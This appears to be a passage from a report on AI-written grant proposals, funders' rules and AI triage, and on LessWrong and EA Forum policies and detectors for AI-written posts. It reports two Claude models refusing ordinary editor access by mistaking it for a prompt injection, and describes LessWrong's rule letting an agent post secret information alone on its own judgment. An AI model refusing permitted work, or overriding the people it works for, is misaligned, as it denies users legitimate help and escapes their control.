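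Disqualifying agent-written proposals also gives applicants a reason to hide that an agent wrote them. In the invented example with a severe sanction, where an applicant lost 1 unit by disclosing, hiding was in the applicant's interest only if the chance of being caught was below 10%. At NIH, someone who admits that an agent wrote the proposal also forfeits the application. If that loss counts as 2 more units, the applicant loses 3 by admitting it, and hiding is in their interest up to a 30% chance of being caught. The rule may well deter people from using an agent, but it gives those who have used one less reason to admit it.

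NIH paired the rule with a limit it can enforce without detecting AI use. Each principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project, may submit at most six applications a year, including resubmissions but not training or conference grants. NIH had seen investigators use AI tools to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. Only 1.3% of applicants sent more than six in 2024, so the limit affects only extreme cases. It would not prevent most applicants from using AI to send two applications instead of one, which would roughly double the reviewers' work.

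The National Science Foundation holds investigators responsible for the content of their proposals but does not require them to disclose AI use.

### Declaration and human involvement in the UK

The Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement* sets out a common position for UK funders. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public funder, the research charity Wellcome and five other bodies revised it in June 2026. They let applicants use AI for much more than polishing, including developing hypotheses, analysing data, comparing sources and writing an abstract. Applicants must not use AI to generate an entire application, or sections of one, "without human involvement".

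The funders differ on whether applicants must declare AI use. The joint statement recommends acknowledging AI output as best practice. UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* expects applicants to be transparent and lists substantive uses that "could be declared". Wellcome's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process* requires applicants to declare substantive use and treats failure to do so as a breach. UKRI and Wellcome both exempt minimal uses such as translating into English, improving the English and reducing the word count. Reducing the word count is not always minimal, since an agent that cuts a 6,000-word draft to 4,000 words also decides which arguments to drop.

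A small human contribution is enough to keep a proposal from being produced "without human involvement." A researcher who gives FundingClaw her notes and stops it once to correct the outline has certainly been involved, even if the agent chose the scientific questions and wrote every sentence. It is unclear whether typing the prompt alone would count, because neither UKRI nor Wellcome says. Both define generative AI as a tool for making new content, and neither mentions agents. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026), in the edition completed in October, do describe agents that tackle complex tasks with some planning and autonomy.

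UKRI and Wellcome also promise that a declaration will not affect the assessment, which addresses the disclosure penalty. UKRI forbids reviewers to speculate about whether an applicant used AI, which addresses false suspicions like the physicists'. If the promise holds, declaring AI use does not hurt an applicant's chances, so there is no advantage in hiding it. But Raj and colleagues found that readers told to judge a story's objective quality still rated it lower when it had an AI label, so telling reviewers to ignore AI use may not be enough. Withholding the declaration from reviewers would be safer, but neither policy specifies whether they see it.

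If UKRI upholds an allegation of research misconduct, even in part, it can reject the application, indefinitely bar the person from applying, remove them from a project, end the funding or reclaim unspent money. Wellcome investigates concerns about misuse of AI and holds applicants responsible for removing false or invented material from its output.

CRANE (2026), an academic network for cyber security research funded by one of UKRI's councils, let applicants to its June call for proposals use AI tools without declaring it. Applicants remained responsible for the proposal's content, scope and feasibility.

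| Funder | What makes a proposal acceptable | Declaring AI use |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | AI did not substantially develop it or any section | No rule in the notice |
| NSF | Investigators answer for the content | Encouraged |
| UKRI | A human took part in generating it | Expected for substantive use |
| Wellcome | A human took part, answers for the content and declared the AI's part | Required for substantive use |
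| CRANE | Applicants answer for the content | No rule in the call |

None of these rules requires applicants to show that they understand the proposal, which Mirończuk thinks responsibility depends on. The European Research Council (ERC), the EU's funder of investigator-led research, does expect its reviewers to understand the whole proposal as a core part of their job. Its *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) therefore bars them from using an AI summary in place of the proposal, even one from a model that runs on their own computer. They also may not upload any part of the proposal to an outside tool.

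However, a reviewer may have a secure local model expand bullet points into a full report, provided that it adds no new judgements. The ERC would rather receive the bullet points, since it cares more about a report's content than its presentation. Its announcement of the guidelines stresses that reviewers remain fully responsible for their assessments (ERC, 2026). The test for a review is therefore whether the reviewer understood and judged the proposal, and AI may supply some of the wording. A similar test for applicants would let an agent write the prose of a proposal but not choose its questions or methods. This is close to Mirończuk's distinction between routine and cognitive delegation, though a funder would need some way to check who chose the questions and methods.

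### More applications and fewer weak ones

Authorship rules do little to reduce the number of proposals reviewers must read. Rees and James Wilsdon, who directs the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), compiled figures on hundreds of thousands of applications to 12 funders in Australia, Belgium, Canada, China, Spain, the UK and the EU. According to RoRI, applications rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024 and by 57% between 2022 and 2025, which implies a rise of about a third in 2025 alone. Growth ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. If a funder's number of awards stayed the same, a 57% rise in applications would cut a 20% success rate to about 13%.

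Times Higher Education reports from the same study that 5% of applications fell short of the quality threshold in 2025, down from 20% in 2018. It is unclear whether these figures cover all 12 funders or only the Marie Curie fellowships. The comparison also starts four years before ChatGPT was released, so AI may not account for all of the change.

Rees and Wilsdon think AI played a significant part in the growth but acknowledge that they cannot yet establish the link. Tighter finances are another explanation. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, points out that they have left fewer opportunities in some areas and put more pressure on researchers to win grants. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that applications to UKRI rose by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants halved. Each grant therefore has about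 3.6 times as many applications, and the cut in grants contributed slightly more to this than the rise in applications.

Rees worries more about what he calls quality compression, in which agents improve the weakest proposals but not the best, making it harder for panels to separate excellent ideas from adequate ones. Munger, in *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions*, doubts that panels can do this at all now that everyone uses AI. He relies on a preprint by Martin Bulla and Peter Mikula about Marie Curie applications.

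Whether polish is the problem depends on what AI improves. Suppose a reviewer's score is the sum of the idea's quality, the presentation's quality and the reviewer's error, which vary independently and by equal amounts. The correlation between the score and the idea's quality is then 1/√3, or about 0.58. If AI made everyone's presentation equally good, the correlation would rise to 1/√2, or about 0.71, and good ideas would be easier to spot.

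Rees's prediction holds only if AI also hides differences between the ideas, for example by giving an ordinary idea a plausible method and a convincing section on risks. If AI halves the visible differences between ideas, the correlation falls to about 0.45. The physics experiment cannot test this, because all the plans for a given project shared one idea. The link between heavier AI use and funding at NIH could arise because AI hides these differences, or because it helps people explain good ideas.

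### What funders could judge instead

More than 40 research organisations discussed these pressures in Brussels in September 2026. *Research evaluation in the era of AI*, a joint report by Science Europe and the ERC, records that 20 organisations are using or exploring ways to manage demand, including limits on resubmission, caps on applications, early screening and less frequent calls. Some are also exploring lotteries, AI-assisted screening and distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's proposals. The report calls for common standards and joint experiments. UKRI, which wants to halve its processing times by 2031, began introducing eight measures of its own in October.

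Rees and Wilsdon would shift attention from the written proposal to the investigator, the team and their past work. They suggest that funders use AI to profile applicants' publications, collaborations, methods and careers, and then shortlist people whose record matches what they say in the application. This would check some of the applicants' claims against evidence from outside the proposal. It would also favour people who have been funded before, a risk that Rees and Wilsdon acknowledge and would reduce by ring-fencing some funds.

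Trattner and LaRosa reply that ring-fencing doesn't explain how a newcomer builds a record. They describe a researcher who wants to study AI news systems in a small language that has no dataset yet. A panel could reasonably prefer a rival with preliminary results on an English-language system, and systems in the small language would stay unstudied. They propose limited preparation grants, which funders would judge by how much uncertainty the work resolves. AI may affect track records too, since scientists who use AI tools publish more papers.

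Interviews test more directly whether applicants can defend what they signed. UKRI will use them for higher-risk awards and bans generative AI during them. A researcher who let an agent plan her third work package would have to explain it in person, as the New York students had to explain their projects. The main drawback is time, since a half-hour interview with a panel of five takes two and a half hours of experts' time per applicant. When a Times Higher Education reader suggested interviews, someone replied that they would require more capacity just as easier submission was bringing in more applications. Interviews may also favour confident speakers.

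Caps on how many applications a university can submit save the panel's time, but Salmon cites a UKRI-commissioned review warning that they shift the burden of selection to universities, which may be less experienced at it. For one doctoral training award, UKRI allowed each university to lead only one application. Limits on resubmission apply to individuals. In Times Higher Education's *Beware ‘one strike and you’re out’ submission rule, UKRI warned*, a critic argues that these limits create "single points of failure" in careers that often depend on chance. UKRI replies that improving applications through repeated resubmission puts extra pressure on assessors.

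Another of UKRI's measures is to make fewer, larger and longer awards in the part of its budget that serves government priorities. This means fewer competitions, with more money at stake in each. Hetan Shah, chief executive of the British Academy, objects that in the humanities and social sciences "bigger isn't always better". Couch (2026) asks in *Understanding Changes to the UKRI Funding Strategy* whether the changes will squeeze out some researchers, especially those early in their careers.

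Shorter application forms would save reviewers reading time. They clearly made sense when writing was most of the work of applying, but agents have already removed most of that work. Shorter forms would also give reviewers less detail for telling a workable plan from one that only sounds plausible, and the faults that revealed the AI plans in physics were often in details such as timelines.

The Transmitter's *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (2026) argues for a lottery among proposals above a quality threshold. A lottery would save time, make explicit the luck that already decides many close cases, and spare panels from choosing between proposals they cannot tell apart. But if 95% of proposals pass the threshold, adequate ideas have almost the same chance as excellent ones. A stricter threshold would again require panels to distinguish between similar proposals.

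A lottery also favors people who submit many proposals, and agents make that easier. If each proposal has a 10% chance, someone who submits six has a 47% chance of winning at least once, and someone who submits 40 has a 98% chance. A lottery would need a cap on submissions like NIH's, and probably a check that the applicant can do the work. Distributed peer review needs no cap, because the supply of reviewers grows with the number of applicants. But applicants judge their own competitors and could use agents to write the reviews.

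### Proposals that AI rejected before anyone read them

CRANE's call offered up to about £580,000, enough for 11 of its largest awards. The network warned applicants that it might use AI "in initial assessment", but said that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that a panel would make the final ranking decisions. *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (Times Higher Education, September 2026) reported that AI had rejected half of the proposals before any human saw them. *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (Jones, 2026) reported that CRANE promised to reassess all the applications after a backlash.

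The call's wording did not rule this out. The panel made the final ranking decisions, but proposals that AI had already rejected never reached the ranking. Likewise, holding people accountable for reviews protects only the proposals that people review. The UK funders' joint statement similarly prohibits using generative AI "to make funding decisions" but doesn't specify whether an early rejection is one. Wellcome is clearer. Its staff may use secure AI tools to check whether an application is eligible or within the scheme's remit, but not to assess its quality.

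Applicants were also free to use AI. The AI reviewers of the physics plans preferred the AI-written ones, so an AI screen could have favoured agent-written proposals over those that people wrote themselves. Whether this happened at CRANE is unknown.

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, 2026) gives some idea of how accurate such a screen might be. Thelwall had six open-weight models score 2,267 applications to two of UKRI's councils and compared the results with the original reviewers' scores. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, had an average rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores after ten runs with varied prompts. If the scores follow a bell curve, a screen this accurate that rejected the lower half would discard about three in ten of the proposals that reviewers placed in their top tenth, compared with five in ten if it chose at random.

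Stronger models would probably do better, and the models in the study saw only the sections on vision and approach. But human reviewers' scores also correlated weakly with one another, at 0.24 on average, compared with 0.19 between the model and an individual reviewer. A single human reader rejecting half of the proposals would therefore also have lost many good ones. But an applicant can ask a human reader to give reasons and answer for them.

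UKRI is testing AI assessment on old applications, where it cannot affect who gets a grant. It will compare the AI's conclusions with the panels' decisions. Close agreement would show that AI can reproduce those decisions, but it would not show that they were right if reviewers agree with one another so little. A better test would also track what the funded projects produced, although unfunded projects would have no results to track.

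## AI-written posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum

LessWrong is a forum about reasoning and AI, and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), is for people who want to use evidence to do the most good. Researchers publish and debate much of the work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, on these two sites, often without sending it to a journal first. Readers vote on posts in public and can question the author in the comments. They rely on these votes, known as karma, and on the author's word for some of the checking that peer review would do. Both forums now have rules for AI-written posts, and LessWrong bases its rules on an argument about testimony.

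### From vouching to marked blocks

In March 2025, LessWrong began allowing established users to write with AI if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the result. The moderators asked them to leave out anything they had not verified or did not understand, to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant, and to spend at least a minute per 50 words. That minimum is roughly a third of the time per word that Joshi and Vogel's participants took to write a story unaided. The writer Gwern had suggested a similar rule in *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, under which a person must improve AI text before posting it, unless they post it as a sample of what AI writes.

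The policy also covered AI agents, and those rules are still in force. An agent may type and submit a post only with a human collaborator who has put substantial thought into the post and vouches for it, and the main author must be an existing human account. The one exception is that an agent may post alone if it has information that is not widely known and has concluded, after careful thought, that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects, even if somebody wants to keep it secret. The moderators had in mind an unannounced system at or beyond the known frontier of AI.

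LessWrong changed its rules for people in March 2026. It said its ban on AI style had amounted to a ban on AI writing, which moderators enforced fairly consistently against new users and very inconsistently against established ones. The new policy defines AI output as text that a language model wrote, even if a person then revised it, and text that a person wrote and a model substantially edited. Code, light edits and a person's own account of facts or arguments that AI helped to find are exempt. Authors must put AI output in a marked block that names the model, or in a labelled section that readers can unfold. Software now rejects posts that score too high on an AI detector, from new and established authors alike, and the moderators said they would lower the threshold.

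At the same time, LessWrong opened its editor to agents. An author can give an agent the link to a draft, and the agent can insert text and marked blocks, or only comment and suggest changes if the author prefers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote part of the announcement this way. A LessWrong commenter reported that two later Claude models refused to connect because they took the setup message for a prompt injection, an instruction planted to hijack a model.

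The 2025 rule let authors make AI text their own by working on it for long enough, but under the wording of the 2026 rule, text that a model drafted remains AI output however much a person edits it. First-time users are allowed almost no AI text. People who are not fluent in English can write in their own language and have a model translate it word for word, which the moderators say does not usually trigger the detector.

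### From disclosure to automatic labels

The EA Forum (2026) chose what its moderators call a liberal option, which falls between banning AI text and leaving everything to votes. From May 2026, authors whose posts contained AI-written text had to say so at the top. Some users objected that this would make readers prejudge the posts. The policy's author replied that slightly discouraging the use of AI for final drafts was part of the reasoning, so the disclosure penalty was partly intended.

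The rule failed in two opposite ways. Some people who had used no AI, or had used it only for research, wrote disclosures that nobody had asked for. Others posted low-effort AI text that opened with a claim that the author had substantially edited and endorsed it. Readers could not check such claims, so the rule burdened careful authors and was easy for careless ones to evade. Schilke and Reimann had warned of much the same problem with unenforced mandatory disclosure.

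On 3 July 2026, the forum stopped requiring authors to disclose AI use and began labelling posts itself. Moderators had already been using Pangram, a commercial AI detector, to decide whether an author should have disclosed AI use, and had found it remarkably accurate. Pangram now scans every post, and the forum labels it "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written", or leaves it unlabelled. The moderators use these broad bands to avoid relying on exact scores, and set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. Comments and short posts called quick takes are not labelled. Authors can see the likely label by saving a draft, and can dispute it with the moderators.

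In the earlier calculation, this raises the chance of exposure to nearly one for any text the detector recognises, so not disclosing AI use no longer helps. The remaining way to avoid the penalty is to disguise the text, and an author who can preview the label can keep rewording a draft until the label disappears. If they rewrite the post themselves, this serves the forum's purpose, but they could also ask another model to do it.

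Both forums look mainly at who supplied the words. The table applies their current rules to four ways of producing a post.

| How the post came about | LessWrong | EA Forum |
|---|---|---|
| An agent drafts it and a person posts it unread | Marked block required | Probably labelled entirely AI-written |
| An agent drafts it and a person checks and endorses every sentence | Marked block required | Probably the same label |
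| A person dictates it and AI tidies the transcript | No block if the editing is light | Label only if the detector recognises AI wording |
| AI supplies the question and the argument, and a person writes the words | No block | No label |

Under the written rules, careful checking makes little difference, and an author who takes all their ideas from an agent but writes the post themselves has nothing to mark as AI-written. One EA Forum commenter objected that somebody who repeats a model's faulty reasoning in their own words does more harm than somebody who refines sound reasoning with a model over many drafts. EA Forum moderators also move weak posts off the front page, and they expect this to include nearly all fully AI-written posts.

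### The argument from testimony

The author of LessWrong's 2026 policy credits an essay by a user called TsviBT, *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), with shaping the moderators' reasoning. It begins with an obvious objection. If two people think in different ways but publish identical texts, a reader sees only the text, so how could the thinking matter? TsviBT answers that the way to interpret a text, and the way to deal with the person who published it, depend on the process that produced it. The argument has four steps:

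1. Readers want access to the mind that produced the words, even more than to the words themselves.
2. As of 2025, AI text has no such mind behind it.
3. AI text therefore cannot do what a person's text does in communication.
4. So people should not share AI text as if somebody had written it.

Much of the essay defends the first step. Someone who asserts a claim in public stakes some reputation on it. Others can keep track of how reliable that person is on different subjects, ask them to define a term or give evidence, and see their views change. They can also trace a claim to its origin. In TsviBT's example, David wants to ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got their claims from Eve, David has one witness, not two. AI text makes this mistake easier, since ten posts that repeat a claim from the same model can look like ten people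 who reached it independently. On a forum where readers weigh what several researchers think about a risk, that would lead them to overcount independent opinions.

TsviBT also argues that checking AI text does not justify posting it. If the text contains something surprising that the author has not investigated, the author does not know whether it is true. An author who has investigated it can write something better, even as a stream of consciousness. If the text contains nothing surprising, TsviBT sees little reason to post it. The claim about authors who have investigated is the weakest, because someone with good evidence and poor English may not be able to write a clearer post than a model can. TsviBT would rather read the rough version, but other readers might reasonably choose the clear one.

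The second step is the most disputed. Commenters objected that models do have something like thoughts, and one pointed out that GPT-5 ran code and corrected itself on a research task. TsviBT conceded that models have the mental states needed for grammar and facts, but said they lack the deeper ones that create new concepts. AI systems have since become much better at research, so the claim is harder to defend than it was in 2025.

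LessWrong's moderators object to people posting AI text as their own simply because someone else produced it. The policy's author compares the practice to plagiarism, which both steals credit and misinforms readers about what the poster believes. A reader may ask why the poster is so confident of a claim, only to learn that the poster didn't write the sentence and, on rereading, isn't confident at all. AI editing can cause the same problem by adding qualifiers or swapping words without the poster noticing. This reasoning also fits the exception for agents. An agent with secret information might be a valuable witness, but its words would be its own testimony, not that of a person who pasted them in.

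Raemon, another LessWrong moderator, worries mainly about whether posts are worth reading. In Raemon's view, anyone who posts a statement vouches that it is interesting and a worthwhile part of the conversation, even if it is not their own opinion. By this standard, a generic overview of AI risk could be a bad post even if its author believed every sentence, because it would waste readers' time. A commenter on the EA Forum explains why this matters more with AI. A post normally takes far longer to write than to read, so its existence is some evidence that the author thought it worth the effort, and AI text removes that evidence.

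### Standing by the text, ghostwriting and ideas

Neel Nanda, a researcher in interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), objected that LessWrong's definition of AI output would cover much of his work. He often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Gemini with samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result until he is happy with it. He thought he would have had to mark several popular posts as AI output, including one on how to become an interpretability researcher. He proposed letting authors declare instead that they stand by a post as much as if they had written it themselves. He said that most of the phrasing was his and that he would cut any false testimony the model added.

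The moderators accepted Nanda's posts but rejected his general rule. They regard tidying a transcript as a separate case, and none of the four posts he listed would have triggered the detector. A moderator wrote that a post is fine if its author isn't worried that, when asked to justify a claim, they will find they don't endorse it. Nanda's declaration comes close to that standard. The dispute is about who should decide whether an author meets it.

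Other objectors point to human ghostwriting. An EA Forum commenter noted that busy senior researchers sometimes talk a topic through with a junior colleague, who writes it up, and asked why an AI ghostwriter should need more disclosure than a human one. This objection applies to the moderators' version of the argument, which depends only on someone else having produced the text. A commenter on TsviBT's essay agreed that the two cases are alike but concluded that passing off either kind of text as one's own is bad manners. On this view, ghostwriting used to cause little trouble because few people could afford it. Nick Laing, a frequent poster on the EA Forum, also considers ghostwriting wrong.

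The parallel is imperfect because a junior colleague who understands the subject can notice when the senior one is wrong, and either of them can answer questions afterwards. When an agent writes the post, the signer may be the only person who can answer them. Readers also know that politicians employ speechwriters, whereas LessWrong readers usually assume that the person named wrote the post. An unmarked post misleads them less once a forum announces that it expects AI help. The ghostwriter effect suggests, though, that people who sign AI text without crediting it may not feel that they have misled anyone.

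The most direct objection is that only the ideas matter, and one EA Forum user considered it irrelevant who typed a post. Laing replied that ideas are half of what he wants from a forum, and the other half is contact with the person. He argued that votes can sort good arguments from bad ones, but readers can't tell whose words they are reading. He also finds AI writing samey and would rather lose some decent posts than people's own voices. The two sides want different things from a forum, so better AI writing would not settle the matter for everyone, though Laing expects to change his mind once it is indistinguishable from good human writing.

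A comment on TsviBT's essay uses two hypothetical posts to illustrate when ideas are enough, regardless of their source. One is a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. Anyone can check the number by computer, so it would be just as valuable if AI had found it. The other collects Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses, which would be worthless if AI had made them up. Most alignment posts contain both kinds of material. Readers can rerun published code or follow a proof, but they have to take the author's word that three other methods failed or that a result looked suspicious.

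Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, similarly lets models update documentation for code but writes everything that expresses an opinion or says "I" himself (Willison, 2026). He also removes sentences in which a model invents his reasons, such as a claim that he designed something to make code easier to maintain. LessWrong's moderators are also concerned about invented experiences, so they rejected Nanda's suggestion of tagging posts by how much AI contributed. Knowing that a post is half AI-written would not show readers which statements like "I was surprised" are true.

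### Whether endorsing every sentence is enough

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to write up her experiment, then reads and agrees with every sentence. Her agreement seems to be enough for the factual claims she has checked, because she believes them, can explain them and will lose standing if they are wrong. Similarly, lawyers often draft affidavits that witnesses then swear to, and courts can accept these as the witnesses' evidence, partly because the other side can usually question the witnesses.

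An author's agreement with an AI-written draft is weaker evidence when the draft describes her own thoughts. An agent might write that she expected the opposite result, which sounds plausible and which she may half remember. Zindulka and colleagues found that people often misremember where an idea came from, so she can sincerely agree and still be mistaken. She might also honestly agree with every sentence of a post that leaves out her main doubt. If she had written it herself, she might have mentioned that the third run looked odd, but nothing in a smooth draft would remind her to do so. To supply what is missing, she would have to decide what she wants to say before reading the draft, and by then she has done much of the work of writing.

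A LessWrong moderator called Nanda's declaration roughly the right standard for deciding what belongs in a marked block, but was surprised by how badly people judge whether they meet it. New users do worst, though authors with high karma also misjudge this too often. Authors who believe they stand behind a heavily edited post can ask the moderators to check it and let them leave out the block. Raemon thinks that for more than three-quarters of the site's users, AI should not be a significant part of the writing process.

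Even a careful author can miss a change in meaning. Suppose a model's edits change the meaning of ten claims in a long post, and the author notices each change 90% of the time (invented figures). The chance that the author misses at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. One LessWrong user's experience also supports the moderators. Two-thirds of the way through a long series, this user was dictating posts and having Claude clean them up, and reported that the results were not noticeably worse than usual. On rereading, the user found the cleaned-up transcripts "basically useless" and rewrote practically every sentence, explaining that the drafts had made sense to someone who already understood the subject. The user blamed the dictation more than Claude, but the case still shows how easily a person can approve a text that doesn't say enough.

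The moderators' general impression is less well supported. They notice the AI-assisted posts that read badly, and may assume the good ones were written without AI. Nanda's posts had been popular on the site before he described how he made them. A fair estimate would require sampling authors who say they stand by their AI-assisted posts and questioning them about claims that someone else picked.

Essays on writing with AI disagree about whether people should let a model write their text. Mills (2026), in *Don't Let LLMs Write For You*, warns that attentive readers will recognise AI prose and judge the author for it. Mills, who edits drafts for LessWrong users, approves of asking a model for sources or criticism, but argues that people whose thinking is clear can and should write the text themselves. Stafiniak (2026), in *In Defense of Writing With an LLM*, takes Mills to be warning that AI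 turns vague ideas into polished paragraphs. He replies that Mills focuses on the wrong failures of AI writing, and that a form of the practice is worth defending. He names Claude as co-author, which at least avoids presenting its words as his alone.

Some LessWrong users want to go further and give models their own accounts that gain or lose karma like anyone else's. That would meet part of TsviBT's demand, because readers could follow an agent's record and ask it questions. It would be less useful to a reader who wants to know what the researcher thinks, and the same model could still post from many accounts.

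### Errors by detectors and moderators

Automatic rules are only as fair as the detector they use. The best evidence for Pangram is a 2025 University of Chicago study, quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future*, which found "essentially zero" rates of false positives and false negatives on medium-length to long passages. The physicists who judged research plans blind did far worse. But even a small false-positive rate matters when software scans every post. If a forum received 500 human-written posts a month, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean an average of one wrongful rejection every two months, and a rate of 1 in 100 would mean five every month.

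deBoer, in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, describes a problem with mixed texts. He found that Pangram's verdict on a passage could depend on what surrounded it. AI text inside a human essay could come out as fully human, and human text inside an AI essay as fully AI. He could also write passages himself that Pangram flagged. These were informal tests by a critic who was trying to cause errors, so they don't reveal how often ordinary posts go wrong. They do suggest that the forum labels are least reliable for partly AI-written posts. A label for the whole post is safer than a judgement about one paragraph, and the EA Forum's broad bands help a little.

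The rules have also caught people who did not use AI. In *Nick Laing's Shortform*, Laing reports that LessWrong rejected his first comment there, a few paragraphs on a melatonin study, as AI-written. He says he has never used AI to write or even edit forum posts or comments. When he reread the comment, he was horrified at how much his bland opening sentence sounded like a model. He did not know whether software or a moderator had made the decision. The comment was also fairly short, and the Chicago result applies to longer passages. LessWrong uses its standard notice to invite people to message the moderators if they think a rejection was a mistake. But a newcomer whose first attempt is rejected may leave, whereas an EA Forum author who gets a wrong label can dispute it while the post stays published.

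AI text that detectors miss is harder to count. Nanda's four posts scored 0.0 on LessWrong's detector, although he described the AI assistance as substantial. The moderators took this as a sign that the posts were fine. It also shows that the detector responds to the final wording, so it cannot enforce a definition based on how the text was produced. Text that keeps its author's voice through editing passes the detector, and text from an agent that imitates a human voice well might too. In the discussion of LessWrong's 2025 policy, a moderator said that telling new AI submissions from human ones had become much harder within a month or two, and expected to lose the ability within months. A year later, the forum responded by relying more on software, which will have to keep up with each new model.

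### What labels have done to readers and votes

Neither forum has published figures on how its labels affect readership or votes, so the evidence is users' reactions. LessWrong sets AI-written blocks in a different font with a marker at each end, but this was so subtle that several people could not tell where the blocks ended. One reader thought that only the paragraph under the model's name was AI-written. A moderator explained that the blocks were meant to let curious readers find out where a text came from without being so conspicuous that authors would avoid using them. Some users still apply the disclosure penalty that this design tries to limit. One mostly skips the blocks, and another joked that they would show whom to ignore. Nanda expected to read them as a sign of probable low quality.

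In *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, a daily reader complained after the labels arrived that the full list of posts had become tiring to read. The reader described 15 to 20 posts a day, many by brand-new users and with a single upvote, and suspected that bots were signing up and posting on their own. The reader wanted to support newcomers but could no longer find the ones who had written something themselves. Pangram had already flagged many of the posts, but the label did not appear in the list, so readers had to open a post to see it.

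The complaint received about 50 karma, which upset another member, who had joined six years earlier. They work more than 60 hours a week and write slowly, so they often have to choose between developing an idea with a chatbot and not posting it. They said the hostility had already discouraged them from posting at times. The head of CEA's online team replied that the forum would keep judging posts case by case. He gave the example of a post on animal welfare technology that might never have been written if its two authors hadn't spoken their detailed thoughts to a model.

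These reactions don't show how much readers were responding to the label and how much to the text. Posts by unknown users with vague titles would probably get few votes even without a label. The EA Forum could measure the label's effect with data it already has, by comparing posts that score just above the boundary for "Partly AI-written" with posts just below it. The two groups should be nearly the same except for the label, so a gap in votes or reading time would be a fair estimate of its effect. Since authors can preview the label, the forum would first have to check whether suspiciously many posts fall just under the boundary, which would mean that some authors had reworded their drafts to avoid the label.
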